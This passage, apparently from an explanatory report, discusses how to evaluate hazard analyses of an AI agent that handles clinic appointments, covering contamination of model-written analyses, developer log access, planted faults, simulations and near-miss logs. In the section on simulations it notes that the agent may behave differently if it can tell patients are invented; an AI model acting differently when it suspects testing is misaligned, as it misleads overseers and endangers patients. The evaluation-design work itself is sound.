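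Updating a hazard list after each incident is good for safety, but the updated list can't be used on its own to measure foresight. Suppose ten kinds of incident each happen five times, and the original list covers four of the kinds. It covers 20 of the 50 incidents, or 40%. If the analysts add each missing kind after it first happens, the updated list also covers the next four incidents of each of the other six kinds. That raises the total to 44 of 50, or 88%, although the analysts foresaw no more than before. The researchers should therefore score the original list and let the company use the updated one.

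### When the analyst is a language model

A language model that writes an STPA of the clinic's agent may have been trained on reports of similar incidents. If researchers score its list against those incidents, they may be measuring recall rather than the ability to predict hazards. A forward-looking test avoids this by using only incidents that happen after the analysis is written.

Researchers who can't wait could use incidents that became public after the model's training data ends. They would have to switch off its web search and keep a fixed copy of the model, because the company that runs it might update it with newer data. If the model's analysis covers 80% of the incidents from before the cutoff and 50% of those from after it, the 50% is the better estimate of how well it predicts hazards. The gap suggests that the model recalled some of the earlier incidents from its training data,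 though the later ones may also have been harder to foresee.

Asking the model whether it recognizes an incident is a weaker check. If it describes details that were not in the question, its training data probably included an account of the incident. But a model that can't describe the incident may still have been trained on an article about it and learned that agents confuse quoted emails with new requests.

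People also bring knowledge from earlier tests. Some analysts in the American HRA study had taken part in the Halden study, and most knew its results. Liao and colleagues suggest that this may have helped them predict better. Such knowledge is useful in practice, but a comparison of methods is fair only if every group has the same knowledge. To find out what STPA adds, researchers should compare a model's STPA with a brainstorm by the same model, since both lists draw on the same memory.

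A researcher could run the model 50 times and publish only the best list, or merge all 50 lists and claim very high coverage. The rules should state in advance how many runs count, how the researchers will combine them, and how much computing each method may use.

### Getting the data from the developer

The developer of the clinic's agent would hold the logs showing which email the agent read and which command it gave. If the developer also chose which incidents to share, it could leave out the embarrassing ones, and those may be the ones its analysts missed. The contract should give an outside organisation access to all the logs from the first day. To protect patients' privacy and the company's secrets, that organisation could publish the coverage figures without the incidents.

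The clinics offer a partial check on the developer's logs, because they keep their own appointment records and hear patients' complaints. If the clinics know of 40 incidents and only 25 appear in the logs, either the logs are faulty or the developer hasn't shared all of them. An agent that works only inside an AI company has no outside customers, so researchers would depend almost entirely on the company's cooperation.

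### Planted faults, simulations and near-miss logs

A forward-looking test could take a year or more. Researchers can get some answers sooner by planting faults in a design and counting how many the analysts find. For example, they might let the agent read a copy of the appointment calendar that is ten minutes out of date. Unlike with natural faults, the researchers know exactly how many planted faults there are to find.

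Planted faults give another estimate of how many hazards an analysis has missed. If a team finds 15 of 20 planted faults, or 75%, and also finds 30 natural ones, the design may contain about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 natural faults. That estimate is too low if the planted faults are easier to find. The choice of faults can also favour a method, since an STPA expert would probably plant the kinds of fault that STPA analysts look for. Planted faults can therefore show that analysts miss problems of a known kind, but not how often they would foresee what goes wrong in a real clinic.

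Simulated deployments let researchers see which of the listed hazards occur when the agent deals with invented patients. The Halden study had only 14 crews, but researchers can run a software agent thousands of times. If the agent never fails in 3,000 independent runs, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.1%. Researchers can also run the original design without the safeguards, which would be unethical with real patients, and count how many of the predicted failures the safeguards prevent.

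A simulation is still limited to what its designers included. The NRC notes that a simulated emergency is only one way a type of failure can happen, so the crews' results apply directly only to that version. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that the patients are invented. Simulations can show that a predicted failure is possible and how often it happens under known conditions, but not how often it happens in real clinics.

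Near-miss logs come from real use. Each time a receptionist refuses a cancellation the agent has proposed, the log records an incident in which no patient was harmed. Researchers could collect 93 near misses much faster than 93 injuries, and learn whether the analysts had foreseen the dangerous situations that arise in ordinary work. They could not assume that the analysts had foreseen the same share of the rare failures that nobody catches.

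These logs can also favour the analysis being tested. If the company designed its alarms using the STPA list, the alarms will mostly record hazards on that list. Suppose that 80 of 100 dangerous situations are on the list and 20 are not, and that the alarms catch 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second. The log will contain 72 listed situations and two others, so the list will appear to cover 97% of dangerous situations instead of 80%. Checking a random sample of sessions in which no alarm went off would help correct this.

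The company could use the same stored lists for all of these tests. It could start with planted faults and simulations before launch, add near misses in the first months, and compare the lists with actual harm as incidents accumulate. If the STPA teams did well on planted faults but no better than the brainstorm teams on real incidents, the planted faults were probably too much like the ones STPA analysts already look for.
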